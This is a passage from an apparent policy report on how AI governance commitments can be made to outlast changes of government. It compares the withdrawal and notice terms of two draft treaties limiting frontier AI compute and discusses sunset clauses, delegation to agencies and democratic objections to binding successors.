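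The change may lose the bill the support from both parties that would otherwise help to protect it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not agreed to the new version and that Trahan may go ahead without him. They expect that states may move faster than Congress anyway, since Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November.

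State laws are only a partial substitute for a federal commitment to a foreign partner. A state cannot sign a treaty, and it has no access to the classified information that some tests require. Companies can also maintain part of a commitment, as Microsoft does by working with both the American and British institutes. But the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models showed that the federal government can cut off foreign access regardless of a company's plans.

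### Withdrawal terms in draft AI treaties

No government has proposed a treaty that would limit the most advanced AI, but researchers have drafted terms for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the general reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. The full treaty would come in stages. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to a similar limit on computing power, and focuses on how that limit should end.

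| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that threaten a country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice period | 12 months | 4 months |
| Condition for leaving | Give up or disable large clusters of AI chips and chipmaking equipment | None proposed |
| Review | Conference every three years | Members agree on conditions for relaxing the limit, or extend or end the agreement |

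Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on the time it takes to build a data centre. If a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up, members need to be free of the agreement before that country can use the chips. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

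Neither notice period would bind a new American president for a full term. If a president gave notice on 20 January 2029, the United States would be out on 20 May under Finke's terms and on 20 January 2030 under those of Scher and colleagues. Requiring "extraordinary events" adds little protection, because arms control treaties with this wording generally let the withdrawing government judge whether the events have occurred. George W. Bush used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

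The real barrier to leaving in the draft by Scher and colleagues is the condition that a country first give up its chips. A country that did so would gain nothing by leaving, and if it then tried to build dangerous AI, the other members could respond with sabotage or even military strikes. But a government that wanted to resume development would be more likely to cheat while remaining a member, or to leave without giving up its chips, which is the danger Helfer describes. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to exit are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing weapons despite sanctions.

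Finke instead chooses a five-year term for the same reason, arguing that governments are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. But if AI companies expected the agreement to lapse, they could spend the five years preparing to expand as soon as it ended, and they would know when to lobby. Every five-year agreement would also span at least one American presidential election.

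### The case against binding successors

Voters who replace a government usually expect the new one to be able to change policy. A government that writes strict exit terms into an agreement shortly before losing an election takes some of that choice away from them. Investment treaties can also limit that choice. Huikuri and Shim note that Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power both led to costly disputes with foreign investors. Germany left the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2023, but the treaty protects existing investments for another 20 years, at least for investors from outside the EU.

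This objection is strongest when a narrow majority binds its opponents to a policy for decades. It is much weaker against devices that only require a vote to repeal a commitment. A president who cancels a commitment alone on his first day in office is not obviously acting more democratically than a legislature that debates its repeal. Partners also have a fair claim to some notice, since they may have changed their own laws or spent money relying on the promise.

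Another reason for caution is that technology can make a rule out of date before the rule becomes hard to change. Scher and colleagues point out that a fixed amount of computing power produces more capable models as methods improve, so any compute threshold will need revision. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent testing of AI, argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" (Fathom (2026)). It prefers the FRONTIER Act's approach of licensing private auditors who can improve their methods, an idea it helped develop.

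Lawmakers can deal with part of this problem by fixing the duty in law and leaving the technical details to an agency. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a technical body change definitions, subject to a veto by the leading members, but requires their consensus to change the treaty's purposes. A hostile successor government can still weaken the duty by changing the details. If an agency raises a threshold until no model qualifies, the statute stays in force but no longer requires companies to do anything.

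Lawmakers also have to decide whether a commitment lapses or continues if nobody acts. The Great American AI Act draft has a three-year expiry date, so opponents of its auditing duties would only have to prevent a vote on renewing them. If the law instead required a review after three years but otherwise continued, opponents would have to pass a repeal. Because 41 senators can block most bills in the US Congress, the expiry date makes the commitment much easier to end.
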